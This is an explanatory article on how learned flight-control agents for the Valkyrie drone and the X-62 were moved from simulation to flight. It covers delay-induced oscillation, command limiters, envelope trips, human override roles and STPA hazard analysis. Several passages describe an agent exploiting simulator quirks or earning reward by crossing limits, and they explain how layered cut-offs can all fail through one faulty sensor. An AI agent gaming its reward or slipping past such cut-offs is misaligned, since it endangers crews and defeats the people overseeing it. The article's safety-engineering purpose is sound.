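Van Hamersveld's team trained their network on 40 to 50 readings a second, but on early test flights the aircraft's software delivered only 10 to 20, so a reading could be up to a tenth of a second old before the next one replaced it. The team counted matching the two rates among their key insights. They had also given the network the time elapsed in the current chase as an input, which stayed small in simulation because every episode ended. On the aircraft, the program ran continuously while a pilot switched its authority on and off. The elapsed time climbed far beyond anything in training and the network behaved unpredictably, so the team removed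 that input.

Delay can turn a good correction into an oscillation. Suppose a gust rolls an aircraft 10 degrees past the bank angle the agent wants. Ten times a second the agent reads the error and commands a roll equal to half of it. If x(n) is the error after n steps and each reading is d steps old, then

x(n + 1) = x(n) − 0.5 · x(n − d)

| Time since the gust | Error with no delay | Error with 0.1 s delay | Error with 0.3 s delay |
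|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10° | 10° | 10° |
| 0.4 s | 0.6° | −2.5° | 5° |
| 0.8 s | 0° | 0.6° | −12.5° |
| 1.5 s | 0° | 0° | 15° |
| 2.2 s | 0° | 0° | −17.8° |

With the 0.3-second delay, the error is exactly zero after half a second, but the agent is still receiving the 10-degree error from three steps earlier, so it keeps rolling the aircraft. Each swing is larger than the last. At this delay, the swings grow whenever the agent's commands are meant to remove more than about 45 per cent of the error per step. Training without delay does not favour a gentler correction, because the strong one works better in that simulator. Each command in the growing oscillation could be within a fixed minimum and maximum, so the Valkyrie's command limiters, which Bowers and Thomas describe as not taking earlier commands into account, might let it through.

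AACO's agents also had to change aircraft. The Valkyrie weighs a fraction as much as an F-16, cannot fly faster than sound, and has a different engine and flight computer. The X-62 can imitate other aircraft, but the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said it flew as an F-16 in the December 2022 tests. AFRL also reported that Wilson told the November 2022 meeting the team used "digital twin models", which are detailed simulations of a particular aircraft. The team therefore probably retrained or adjusted its agents on a model of the Valkyrie, but no source confirms this.

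### Leaving the control surfaces to the flight computer

AACO removed part of the problem by having the agent command load factor and roll rate while the host flight computer moved the control surfaces.

Suppose an agent in level flight must increase its load factor from 1 g to 3 g, and the real tail surfaces are 20 per cent less effective than the simulated ones. If the agent sets the surfaces itself, using the deflection it learned in simulation, it gains only 1.6 g and reaches 2.6 g. If it commands 3 g instead, the flight computer measures 2.6 g and increases the deflection until the load factor reaches 3 g, so the agent does not have to correct for the simulator's error.

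This also makes two different aircraft look more alike to the agent. In a level turn, the rate at which the nose swings round is

ω = g√(n² − 1) / V

where n is the load factor, V the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. Neither the weight nor the shape of the aircraft appears in the formula. An F-16 and a Valkyrie that both hold 3 g at 200 metres per second both turn at about 8 degrees a second. They differ in how quickly they reach 3 g and in how much speed the turn costs them. If AACO used the same commands on the X-62, which it has not said, much of what the agents had learned about the geometry of an engagement would have carried over.

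The X-62 works in a similar way. An onboard software module passes the aircraft's state to the experimental program and converts the program's commands into actuator movements (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). DARPA's agents controlled stick, rudder and throttle, but an F-16's stick only sends what Search calls a "request" to the flight control system. The airframe doesn't return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance, so the control system has to stabilise it continuously. Search concludes that an agent that moved the control surfaces directly would be unlikely to succeed. The Dutch network did this successfully, but on a small, slow aircraft that a person could fly without stabilising software.

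This arrangement does not remove every error. The flight computer takes time to carry out the agent's commands, which has much the same effect as the delay in the example above. Van Hamersveld's team built a conventional autopilot for comparison, and in simulation it took 0.16 to 0.20 seconds to build up a commanded acceleration, overshot by 15 to 26 per cent, and needed at least a second to settle. Errors in thrust also remain, because the flight computer measures and corrects load factor but does not correct the thrust that a throttle setting produces. If the simulated engine was stronger than the real one, the aircraft will come out of each turn slower than the agent learned to expect.

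### The test ladder

| Stage | What became real | What stayed simulated or different |
|---|---|---|
| AFSIM | Nothing | Everything |
| X-62 sorties | Air, airframe, engine, instruments | The aircraft type, the opponent |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | The Valkyrie's flight computer | Air, airframe, engine |
| Ground tests | Probably the whole aircraft and its radio links | Airflow and flight |
| Valkyrie flights | The Valkyrie in the air | Opponents, sensors, weapons |

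This is the order in the photo caption, which has no dates for the middle stages. The hardware-in-the-loop tests may have overlapped with the X-62 sorties.

AFSIM gave the agents a large amount of experience but did not remove any of the differences between simulation and reality. The one safeguard Wilson mentioned was that the team switched to other simulation environments around live flights. This can expose an agent that has learned to exploit a quirk of one simulator, because it will often do badly in another that lacks the quirk. The library that Merrick and colleagues built makes it easier to switch simulators, including from crude ones to detailed ones, though AACO may not have used it.

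The hardware-in-the-loop tests connected the agent to the computer that would carry out its commands. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents, so the connection between them was an obvious place for mistakes. For instance, aeronautical engineers often count acceleration as positive downwards and load factor as positive upwards, and a program that confuses the two turns a command to pull up into a command to push down. A ground test reveals this error immediately, and it also reveals late messages and commands in the wrong units. It cannot reveal errors in the simulated aerodynamics, because the aircraft's motion is still simulated. If the engineers use the same aircraft model for training and for the ground test, an agent that has learned to rely on the model's errors will still pass.

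The Air Force has not said what the remaining ground tests involved. Such tests would normally check that the radio links work, that the agent loads and starts, and that the cut-offs disconnect it. Because the Valkyrie launches by rocket, the team could not have prepared for flight with fast runs along a runway, as test pilots do with a new aeroplane.

In flight, the agent had to deal with changes of control as well as real air. During a sortie, control of the Valkyrie passed between a human pilot, a conventional autopilot and the agent, according to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. A training episode usually begins with the agent already in control, in conditions its designers chose. In the air, it takes over at whatever speed and attitude the aircraft has at that moment. The trouble with the Dutch team's clock shows how an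 ordinary switch of control can put a network in a situation it wasn't trained for.

### The X-62 flights of December 2022

The X-62 flew 12 times with agents in control between 1 and 16 December 2022. Lockheed Martin, which built the aircraft, said the agents flew it for more than 17 hours in total, FlightGlobal reported. The flights tested agents from two programmes. AACO's agents flew one-on-one engagements beyond visual range against a simulated adversary. The agents of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) flew close-range dogfights, also against computer-generated opponents. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes, and pilots sometimes tested both within hours of each other.

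Nobody has published how the flights or hours were divided between the two programmes. According to the photo caption, AACO's agents had flown ten X-62 sorties by July 2023. If all ten took place in December, that would leave only two flights for DARPA, which says its teams flew "multiple flights over several days". So either the programmes shared some flights or AACO flew the X-62 again in 2023.

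The two tasks also depend on different parts of the simulator. In a gunfight at 3,000 feet, a one-degree error in where the nose points moves the aim by 52 feet, more than the wingspan of an F-16, so small errors in the simulated airframe can decide the result. Beyond visual range, an agent has minutes to correct its heading, and errors in the simulated sensors and missiles matter more. The X-62 flights could reveal errors in the airframe model but not in the sensor and missile models, because the missiles and the sensor data about the enemy were simulated in flight too. The flights therefore tested AACO's agents less thoroughly than DARPA's.

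Almost all official comments on differences between simulation and flight come from the DARPA side. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He said such differences were to be expected but did not describe them. DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage because the X-62 carried a safety pilot who could take over. More than a year later, Hefron still listed gaps between simulated and real tests among the programme's lessons, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). An AACO official said only that it was critical to fly the agents "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights".

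*Autonomy for the World*, by the contractor Shield AI, says that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one" and gives an example. On early flights, pilots found the company's agent too aggressive as it closed in for a gunshot, and they suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance. Engineers built the rule into training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. The simulated aerodynamics may have been accurate in this case, with only a penalty missing from the training.

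### 100,000 lines of changes

ACE's teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 X-62 flights, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). The flights took place in three test periods between December 2022 and September 2023, and in some the agents flew against a crewed F-16. In one four-week period, the teams changed more than 30,000 lines and adjusted up to 8 million network parameters per agent, Shield AI said in The Aviationist's interview *AI Agents in Action* (2024).

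The line count is a poor measure of how much the agents changed, because a network's behaviour comes mostly from its weights. Johns Hopkins APL, which built the software linking the agents to the X-62, coordinated changes to the agents and also to test points, control laws and other onboard programs. The count does show how fast the teams could work. They could load new software while the aircraft waited to take off, and switch between versions of an agent in the air.

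Such rapid updates make it harder to combine evidence from separate flights. A safe flight on Monday is weaker evidence about Thursday's if engineers have adjusted millions of the agent's parameters in between. The method also relied on a safety pilot in the cockpit, so AACO could not have copied it directly on the uncrewed Valkyrie. AACO used the X-62 in a similar way, updating agents from flight data and flying them again within hours, but its two announced Valkyrie flights were four weeks apart. How much its software changed between them is not public.

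### The usual remedies

The most common remedy, called domain randomisation, is to train in many slightly different simulators. At the start of each episode, the program draws random values for properties such as drag, weight and delay, so the agent has to find a policy that works across the whole range. In *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, a small drone trained with drag up to 50 per cent above or below its estimated value and delays of 4 to 36 milliseconds.

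In the bank-angle example, if delays in training range up to 0.3 seconds, an agent that removes half the error at each step scores badly in the episodes with the longest delays. An agent that removes a fifth instead overshoots by about 2 degrees at the longest delay and then settles. But with no delay, it takes 1.1 seconds to bring the error below one degree, compared with 0.4 seconds for the stronger correction. The weaker correction is therefore safer across the range of delays, though its slower response without a delay could let an opponent shoot first in a dogfight.

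More randomisation in training doesn't always help. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) reports tests in which researchers removed one kind of randomisation at a time from the training of a drone that flew through narrow gaps. When training already included random pushes and random variation in how the drone responded to commands, also varying the delay settings of its low-level controller made no significant difference to real-world performance.

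Engineers can instead make the simulator more accurate by fitting it to flight data. They move one control at a time in flight, record how the aircraft responds, and calculate the coefficients that best fit the recording. The two approaches complement each other because a more accurate model leaves a narrower range to randomise over. Van Hamersveld's team stopped at a model they called "good enough" and relied on randomisation to cover the remaining error, widening the range to 30 per cent as training went on. They took that figure from other work and are not certain that the range needed to be so wide.

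The third approach, which Wilson called "fly-fix-fly", is to fly the agent, compare the flight with the simulation, correct whichever is wrong and fly again. It can find errors that nobody thought to randomise, such as the wrong telemetry rate, but finding each one takes a flight.

AACO used this last method on the X-62. Beyond that, Wilson said the team had used "numerous techniques" to bridge the gap, and had compared real and simulated performance at several flight-test events. He did not name the techniques or give any results. There is no published account of whether the Valkyrie's agents trained with randomised drag or delay, or of how far the Valkyrie model had been corrected with data from real flights.

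### Measured transfers since 2023

Van Hamersveld's team published a count of successes and failures in the air, which AACO did not. They first used virtual targets, which a program drew into the network's view so that the camera could not cause a failure. Onboard video showed the aircraft passing through a stationary target in five of six attempts. With a moving target, the aircraft came within 3 metres in four of eight attempts, missed by a few metres in two, and steered away in the other two, probably because its estimate of the target's position was wrong. With so few attempts at the moving target, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent.

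The network then chased a real drone whose pilot tried to evade it. The team counted three successes in six attempts. Judging from video stills, the target was about 3, 6 and 8 metres away in those three, though the aircraft probably came closer in two of them. Pilots took over each time to prevent a collision, so nobody knows whether the network would have hit the target. The team did not fly the conventional controllers, so it is also unknown whether learning helped as much in the air as it did in simulation.

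After the flights, the team found that the training program had mixed up two frames of reference, which made turning roughly twice as hard in training as it should have been. The network had intercepted real targets anyway. That is encouraging for transfer, since the error was well outside the 30 per cent range of the randomisation. But this bug happened to make the task harder, and one that made turning too easy could have taught the network to rely on turns that the aircraft couldn't make.

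The nearest recent equivalent to AACO's work is Have Remy, a 2025 project in which Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles. The agents learned in simplified, randomised simulations, and the best moved on to more detailed ones, Aerospace America reports. At least five then flew on the X-62, over about six flights, against simulated missiles. Once, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose over, which left the crew floating in their seats. All three participants who spoke to the magazine judged that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight. *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that the company claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points. It also reports the company's statement that the students reviewed algorithms for monitoring how closely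 an agent in flight reproduces its simulated performance. That comparison would be the most direct measure of the gap between simulation and flight for a fighter-sized aircraft, but Lockheed Martin has not released the results.

### What stayed simulated on the Valkyrie

The simulated opponents in the August 2023 flight produced no wake turbulence and posed no collision risk. If the agent had learned in training to beat the program that controlled them, the flight would have shown the same tactic working again with the agent flying a real aircraft.

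The sensors were simulated too. On the X-62, agents in the ACE programme received the opponent's state directly, as a list of fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data every second. *Search* lists sensor errors such as radar warning receivers reporting threats that aren't there and infrared trackers losing an aircraft that stands out too little against the sky. AACO has not said whether its simulated sensors on the Valkyrie made such errors.

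The Dutch flights show why that matters. The network had trained with periods when the camera lost its target, and in one real chase it intercepted the target despite going 1.7 seconds without a detection. It had never trained with false detections, and in the first chase of a real target it pursued a bird or another aircraft that the camera had locked on to. Agents on the X-62 first used live infrared data to steer an interception in April 2026, in a test Kohler describes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

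The Valkyrie's weapons were also simulated, so a missile model determined which shots counted as hits. If such a model overstates the missile's range, the agent will learn to fire from too far away. The August flight could not have revealed this error if AACO scored it with the same missile model it had used in training.

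## Limits, automatic cut-offs and human override during the tests

Simulation could not rule out dangerous, unexpected behavior in flight, so the test squadron set limits and cut-offs for the agent and had people ready to switch it off. Bowers and Thomas assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the "Autonomy Safety Sandbox" could handle it. Their slides list seven safeguards in three groups.

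| Group | Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Command limiters | Clip each command to a fixed minimum and maximum |
| Aircraft | Envelope trips | Disable the agent when speed or altitude passes a limit |
| Autonomy software | Simulation training | Gives the agent a habit of staying within limits |
| Autonomy software | Second set of envelope trips | Makes the agent disable itself when it passes a limit |
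| Test procedures | Manual disable | Lets the remote pilot switch the agent off at any time |
| Test procedures | Abort limits | Require the team to switch the agent off if it passes any limit |
| Test procedures | Briefings | Prepare the team for unsafe things the agent might do |

### Clipping a command and cutting off the agent

A command limiter does one small calculation. If the agent commands u, the rest of the flight computer receives

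u′ = min( max(u, u_min), u_max )

Suppose the load factor limits are 0 g and 4 g, figures invented here because the Air Force has not published the real ones. If the agent commands 7 g, the aircraft pulls 4 g. If it commands 3.5 g, the command passes unchanged. The agent keeps flying the aircraft in both cases.

An envelope trip responds to what the aircraft is doing rather than what the agent has commanded, and it ends the agent's control. The aircraft needs both trips and command limiters because they catch different failures. An agent can fly into the sea in a steady 30-degree dive, where the load factor is only 0.87, without giving a command that the limiters would stop. Only the altitude trip would end the dive. A sudden 9 g command at a safe height and speed could overload the wing before either had changed enough to set off a trip, so the limiter has to stop it. The hazard analysis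 still found unsafe commands that the limiters would let through.

The slides describe the trips as acting on speed and altitude. The accompanying diagram also seems to route load factor and attitude to the automatic cut-off, so the cut-off may have acted on those too.

Training is the only one of the four software safeguards meant to keep the aircraft away from its limits. It can't guarantee this, because the agent may still earn a higher reward by crossing a limit. The second set of trips is a backup in case both training and the aircraft's own cut-off fail.

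Official accounts report that the safeguards worked but don't describe what they did. King credits the July flight with demonstrating them, and Hamilton said in the Air Force Research Laboratory's July release that the mission had "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". Neither statement makes clear whether the Valkyrie ever reached a limit. If it never did, the flight was a good sign about the agent but hardly tested the cut-offs. By contrast, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes X-62 flights in September 2024 in which pilots deliberately flew at the limits to test a monitor that adjusts commands.

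### The four people in charge

Four people had a part in each test, and each had different information.

| Person | Information | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Test conductor | Voice reports from the others | Starts each test point, orders an abort or a recovery, keeps the aircraft clear of weather and traffic |
| Remote pilot | Aircraft status, autonomy mode on or off, the reason for any automatic cut-off | Flies the Valkyrie, turns autonomy mode on and off, starts a recovery |
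| Autonomy operator | Agent status, the agent's commands, whether the agent is in control | Loads the agent's task, disables the agent |
| Chase pilot | A direct view of the Valkyrie, the weather and nearby aircraft | Reports by voice |

"Recovery" probably means the parachute descent, since the Valkyrie has no other way to land.

The remote pilot's display showed whether autonomy mode was on, while the autonomy operator's display showed whether the agent was flying the aircraft. The hazard analysis treated the difference between these two states as a danger.

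Lipton gives a slightly different account of who could stop the agent. He reports that Elder in the F-15, the team manager in the control tower and Eaton, the flight test engineer, could each power down the AI while the basic autopilot kept running. But Elder could not communicate with the drone, and the slides show only a voice link for the chase pilot. Most likely Elder could call for a shutdown over the radio and someone on the ground would carry it out. He would still have real authority to stop the agent, but the shutdown would take a few seconds longer.

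### One test point from start to finish

A test point is a single planned task with set starting conditions, such as a turn at a given height and speed. The Valkyrie must reach the range before the first one. An AFRL video transcribed by Tech Briefs shows it leaving its launcher under the control of a ground station. According to the abstract published by MIT AeroAstro, the test operations included flight in both civil and restricted airspace. The team had good reason to keep the agent switched off outside restricted airspace, though no source says that it did.

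The slides show which commands pass between the people and the computers. They don't give the exact timing, but the sequence must have been close to this:

1. The test conductor calls the next test point by voice, and the others acknowledge.
2. The autonomy operator loads the task into the agent.
3. The remote pilot turns on autonomy mode in the host flight computer.
4. The agent sends the flight computer a request for control.
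5. The flight computer returns its consent. The agent's load factor, roll rate and throttle commands now pass through the limiters and on to the aircraft.
6. The flight computer keeps sending the agent the aircraft's state and the limits in force.
7. The agent releases control, or a person or an automatic trip disables it.
8. The transition manoeuvre brings the aircraft level and hands it to the remote pilot.

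With this arrangement, no single person or program can put the agent in control. The remote pilot can permit it to fly, but it takes over only after its software has sent a request and the flight computer has accepted it. If the agent's software has crashed, it sends no request, and the pilot or autopilot keeps control. The conditions for accepting a request are not public. An obvious condition would be that speed and altitude are already within limits, because otherwise the automatic cut-off would disable the agent as soon as it took over.

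The X-62 crews used a similar sequence, and the AFRL video includes some of their radio calls. The crew first checked that the aircraft's simulation systems were running properly, then turned on the agent. Someone called the control request, confirmed that the test point was loaded and cleared the aircraft to manoeuvre. The agent flew straight and level until the engagement began after a countdown, which gave the crew a few seconds to notice a bad handover. Nobody has said whether the Valkyrie team also had the agent fly level first.

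A safety trip can end a test point by disabling the agent while the aircraft is in a steep bank with its nose well below the horizon. On the X-62, the safety trips return the jet to its normal F-16 handling, and a pilot on board has a hand near the stick. The Valkyrie's pilot is on the ground, can't feel the aircraft move, and has to work out its attitude from a display before responding.

The transition manoeuvre covers that interval. It is a short script on the aircraft that rolls the wings level, brings the nose to the horizon, steadies the aircraft at its current speed and then gives control to the remote pilot. Rolling first makes sense because the wings' lift points downwards once the aircraft has rolled past 90 degrees, so pulling hard would drag the nose further down. Because the script runs on board, it presumably doesn't have to wait for a radio signal. Even this simple manoeuvre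 introduced risks, which the hazard analysis identified before the first flight.

### Deciding when to step in

Someone has to decide to use the manual cut-off. During flights, Elder watched for differences between the simulation and the real aircraft, and for what the team called "emergent behavior", meaning actions by the drone that might do harm. Because the agent finds its own tactics, harmful behavior may be hard to distinguish from a useful new tactic. When the Valkyrie began a series of rolls that gave its software a better infrared picture, Elder at first thought something was wrong.

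*A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes a more recent case in which a test pilot took over, during the first live flight of the Air Force's autonomy software on a collaborative combat aircraft. The agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside a marked area and work out which way to turn to stay there, a task that would have been easy for an ordinary autopilot. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, so Search commanded a heading that the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision.

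Search also argues that operators should stop treating every surprise as a malfunction, since machine behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected". That is reasonable in combat, where a pilot who cancels every odd manoeuvre loses much of the agent's benefit. The balance is different in a flight test, because an unnecessary cut-off loses one test point, which the team can repeat, while a missed fault can destroy the aircraft or kill the people in the chase jet.

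The Valkyrie's abort limits reduced the need for the remote pilot to judge the agent's manoeuvres. In a dive, the pilot only had to check whether the aircraft had passed an altitude limit the team had agreed before the flight, not whether the dive was a good move. For behaviour that no numerical limit covered, such as a slow oscillation or a turn towards the chase aircraft, the team had only the briefings and its own experience to rely on.

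### Why the test limits sit inside the real ones

A cut-off that triggers at the aircraft's true limit acts too late, because the aircraft keeps moving while the software reacts and the recovery begins. Test teams therefore work inside a smaller "cleared" envelope. Hobbs and colleagues describe this arrangement on the X-62 and on a Learjet they considered for their own experiment. On both aircraft, experimental software can operate only in part of the full envelope, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

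An invented example shows how much room that takes. An aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second when it passes the altitude limit. Two seconds go by before the recovery starts, and the aircraft then pulls up at 3 g. The height it loses is roughly

H = V·sin γ·t + V²(1 − cos γ) / ( g(n − 1) )

where V is the speed, γ the dive angle, t the delay, n the load factor and g the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the descent during the delay. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, the aircraft sinks 100 metres every second, so two seconds cost 200 metres. The second term is the pull-up. About 1 g of the 3 g goes into holding up the aircraft's weight and the other 2 g bends its path upwards, along a circle with a radius of about 2,040 metres. Coming round the last 30 degrees of that circle costs another 270 metres.

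The total is 470 metres, or about 1,550 feet. If the aircraft must never go below 500 metres, the trip has to act at 970 metres or higher, with something extra for altimeter error. The margin changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Lost during the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 m | 270 m | 470 m |
| Speed of 250 m/s | 250 m | 430 m | 680 m |
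| Pull-up at 2 g | 200 m | 550 m | 750 m |
| Delay of 5 seconds | 500 m | 270 m | 770 m |
| Dive at 45 degrees | 280 m | 600 m | 880 m |

The five-second delay is a fair guess for a cut-off that starts with the chase pilot, who has to notice the dive and report it before the remote pilot can react. An abort limit that depends on people needs a wider margin than an automatic one. The aircraft also loses more height if it is banked when the recovery starts. At a bank angle of 90 degrees and a roll rate of 60 degrees a second, levelling the wings takes a second and a half, in which the aircraft loses at least another 150 metres.

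The speed limit also needs a margin, because the aircraft gains speed as it loses height. If thrust just balances drag, an aircraft that starts at 200 metres per second and loses 470 metres reaches √(V² + 2gH), or about 222 metres per second. The maximum-speed cut-off would here have to act about 20 metres per second below the limit. An aircraft can pull 3 g only above about 1.7 times its stall speed, so if a cut-off acts below that speed, the aircraft must pull up more gently and will lose more height.

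The Air Force has not published the Valkyrie's test limits or how the team spaced them. It also hasn't said how quickly the cut-off acted or how much g the aircraft pulled in the transition manoeuvre. Wide margins restrict testing, because raising the minimum altitude leaves less airspace in which to observe the agent. The agent should also have learned to turn back somewhat before reaching the automatic cut-off limits, since otherwise a small overshoot would end the test point.

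Margins of height and speed do not protect the chase aircraft. Elder flew within 1,000 feet of the Valkyrie. If the two were flying side by side at that distance and the Valkyrie began a level 3 g turn towards the F-15, its sideways acceleration would be g√(3² − 1), or about 28 metres per second squared. It would cover the gap in less than five seconds, plus the time needed to roll. Its altitude would stay constant and its speed normal, and limiters might well allow the load factor. A radio call would take too long, so the chase pilot would have to move out of the way. The slides list no automatic limit on the distance to another aircraft. The crew may have kept much further away when the agent was manoeuvring hard.

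### When several layers fail together

Several safeguards are much stronger than one if they fail for unrelated reasons. Take three layers that each miss one emergency in a hundred, again an invented figure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same emergency is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

Now suppose that all three rely on one instrument, and that it is wrong in one emergency out of a thousand. With c as the chance of the wrong reading,

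P = c + (1 − c) × p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1 in 1,000

The system is now a thousand times more likely to fail than first calculated. A fourth layer that used the same instrument would make almost no difference. The psychologist James Reason compared safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up. A shared instrument puts a hole in the same place in every slice. Merlin applies Reason's model to flight-test accidents in *Lessons of History*, a set of NASA slides.

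Airspeed is a good example because so much depends on it. An aircraft measures it by comparing the pressure in a forward-facing tube, called a pitot tube, with the pressure of the surrounding air. Suppose the Valkyrie stalls at 70 metres per second in level flight, and the minimum speed for the test is 130. If a fault makes the reading 50 too high, the aircraft could be flying at 100 while every display and program receives 150.

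The agent has learned to stay above the minimum speed, but it doesn't add thrust because its airspeed input is falsely high, at 150. Neither set of trips activates, because both have a threshold of 130. The remote pilot also sees 150, which looks normal and is well above the abort limit. The command limiters don't depend on the reading, but they may still allow a 4 g turn, which needs twice the stall speed, or 140. If the agent commands that turn when the true airspeed is below 140, the wing stalls. If someone then disables the agent, the transition manoeuvre uses the wrong current speed as its target for steadying the aircraft.

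Only the chase pilot has a separate measurement of airspeed. An F-15 in formation flies at nearly the same speed as the drone and has its own pitot system, so its pilot could notice that the two airspeed readings disagree. In this case the chase pilot would be the most useful safeguard, despite having only a voice link.

A wrong airspeed reading has destroyed a test aircraft before. On 19 January 1995 the X-31, an experimental jet that an international team operated from NASA's Dryden centre, went out of control while returning to base. The pilot ejected and survived. Aviation Week's *Pitot tube icing caused X-31 crash* reports the investigators' finding that ice on an unheated pitot tube had caused the flight controls to be configured wrongly. The X-31 was naturally unstable, and NASA's *Single-string Pitot-static Air Data in Inherently Unstable Aircraft* (1995) explains that its stability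 depended on air data from that single source. According to Check-Six's *X-31 crash site*, the same probe also fed the cockpit instruments, so the pilot could not detect the error from the airspeed indicator.

The X-31 had other layers of protection. Merlin notes that the pilot could have switched to a back-up control mode at any time before losing control, and that simulation had already shown how catastrophic an air-data failure would be. But nobody had acted on the simulation, and most of the team didn't know that the probe's heater switch was inoperative. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 24 07* adds that the unheated probe had been on the aircraft for 20 months and more than 300 flights. Those earlier flights ended without an accident, so they didn't reveal the shared weakness.

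It is not known whether the Valkyrie's two sets of trips shared sensors. The slides describe the agent's own trips as "redundant" and show the host flight computer sending the agent its "UAV state and limit data". If the agent had no other source of data, its trips compared the flight computer's readings with the flight computer's limits, so they would have protected against a fault in the aircraft's cut-off program but not against a bad reading or a mistyped limit. The autonomy software may have had its own satellite receiver or motion sensors, but the diagram doesn't show any.

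It is also unclear how separate the agent's trips were from the agent. Hobbs and colleagues wanted their safety monitor to be completely independent of the neural network, which would handle performance and the mission while the monitor handled safety. The Valkyrie's own envelope trips come close to that independence, because a different programme had built the aircraft. A trip by which the agent "disables itself" is less reassuring. If it was a few lines of conventional code beside the network, bad weights could not affect it, but a crash of the whole program could. If the network had to produce the command to disable the agent, the trip was only as reliable as the network's training.

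The three procedural safeguards are closer to one layer than three, because they all depend on the same people. Manual disable and the abort limits both require the team to watch the right display and send a command over a working radio link, and the briefings prepare the team to do both well. People can stop paying attention. In 1984 a B-1A bomber crashed on a test flight in which warning lights had come on repeatedly and the pilot had reset them each time. Merlin records that the crew ended up ignoring an important warning. In the control room, staff had turned away from their charts to discuss the previous test points, and nobody was monitoring the data.

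If the radio link fails, operators lose every ground-based safeguard, and only the onboard software remains. A conventional drone that loses contact follows a fixed, preapproved set of actions. No published source describes what the Valkyrie would have done if it had lost contact while the agent was flying.

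## What the hazard analysis found before the first flight

Before the July flight, the test team examined these safeguards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. The team found that the command limiters let some dangerous commands through, and that engineers could not easily change the limits at which the aircraft cut off the agent. The remote pilot had no direct indication of whether the agent was flying, and the manoeuvre meant to return the aircraft safely to human control carried its own risks. All of these problems could arise even when every part of the aircraft was working properly.

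### How STPA works

In a conventional hazard analysis, engineers list the parts of a system, estimate how often each one fails and work out what each failure would cause. This suits pumps and wiring, but software can cause an accident while doing what its designers intended. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front in a planned test. The designers had programmed the software to choose another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

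An STPA team starts with the losses it wants to prevent and then lists the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For their hypothetical formation flight, Have Leash, Hobbs and colleagues listed five losses, including death or injury, a damaged aircraft and a failed mission. Their six hazards include flying too close to another aircraft, losing control and leaving the permitted airspace. A failed engine is a possible cause of a hazard, so the team considers it later in the analysis instead of listing it as a hazard.

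The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run down the page from people to computers to the aircraft, and feedback runs up. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a process model, the handbook's term for its picture of what is happening below it. Many accidents begin when this model is wrong.

Next, the team takes each command in the diagram and works out when it would be unsafe. There are four forms of unsafe control action, which the handbook illustrates with a computer that brakes an airliner automatically:

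- **The controller does not give a command that is needed.** The computer fails to brake after landing.
- **The controller gives a command that causes a hazard.** The computer brakes during take-off.
- **The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The computer brakes too long after touchdown.
- **The command stops too soon or lasts too long.** The computer releases the brakes while the aircraft is still going fast.

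An unsafe action stays on the list even when a safeguard ought to catch it, since the safeguard may not work on the day.

Finally, the team looks for scenarios that could cause each unsafe action. Bowers and Thomas give the example of an uncrewed jet landing on an aircraft carrier. Its computer estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideslip at altitude and abandons the landing because the estimate is too high, although there is too little fuel for another attempt. A remote operator could force the jet to land, but expects it to land anyway because the wind reported from the surface is acceptable and the computer doesn't share its own estimate. When the operator finds out, it is too late to order a landing. A better wind estimate, a fuel check in the computer's rule, or a message on the operator's display would prevent this.

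### Eleven days of analysis

The team held three sessions. The first lasted four days, combined training with analysis, and covered only the aircraft. The second lasted five days and added the agent, again with some training. In the third, which lasted two days, the team examined the AI in more detail. The sessions followed the normal airworthiness and safety assessments, according to the abstract published by MIT AeroAstro, so the safeguards had already passed them.

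The team concentrated on how people would run the tests and treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time. They only had to establish whether the aircraft and the people around it could cope with any command the agent might send. They did not have to predict what a large neural network would do in every situation, which nobody could have done in eleven days. However, the analysis did not estimate how likely a bad command was, so an agent that would have pulled dangerously hard once in a thousand hours was treated the same as one that would have done it every minute.

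Air Force testers had used the method before. While studying at MIT, Montes applied it to an Air Force flight test in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (2016). Hobbs's team describes that test, Have Raider, as a trial of conventional software that flew the aircraft now called the X-62 into formation.

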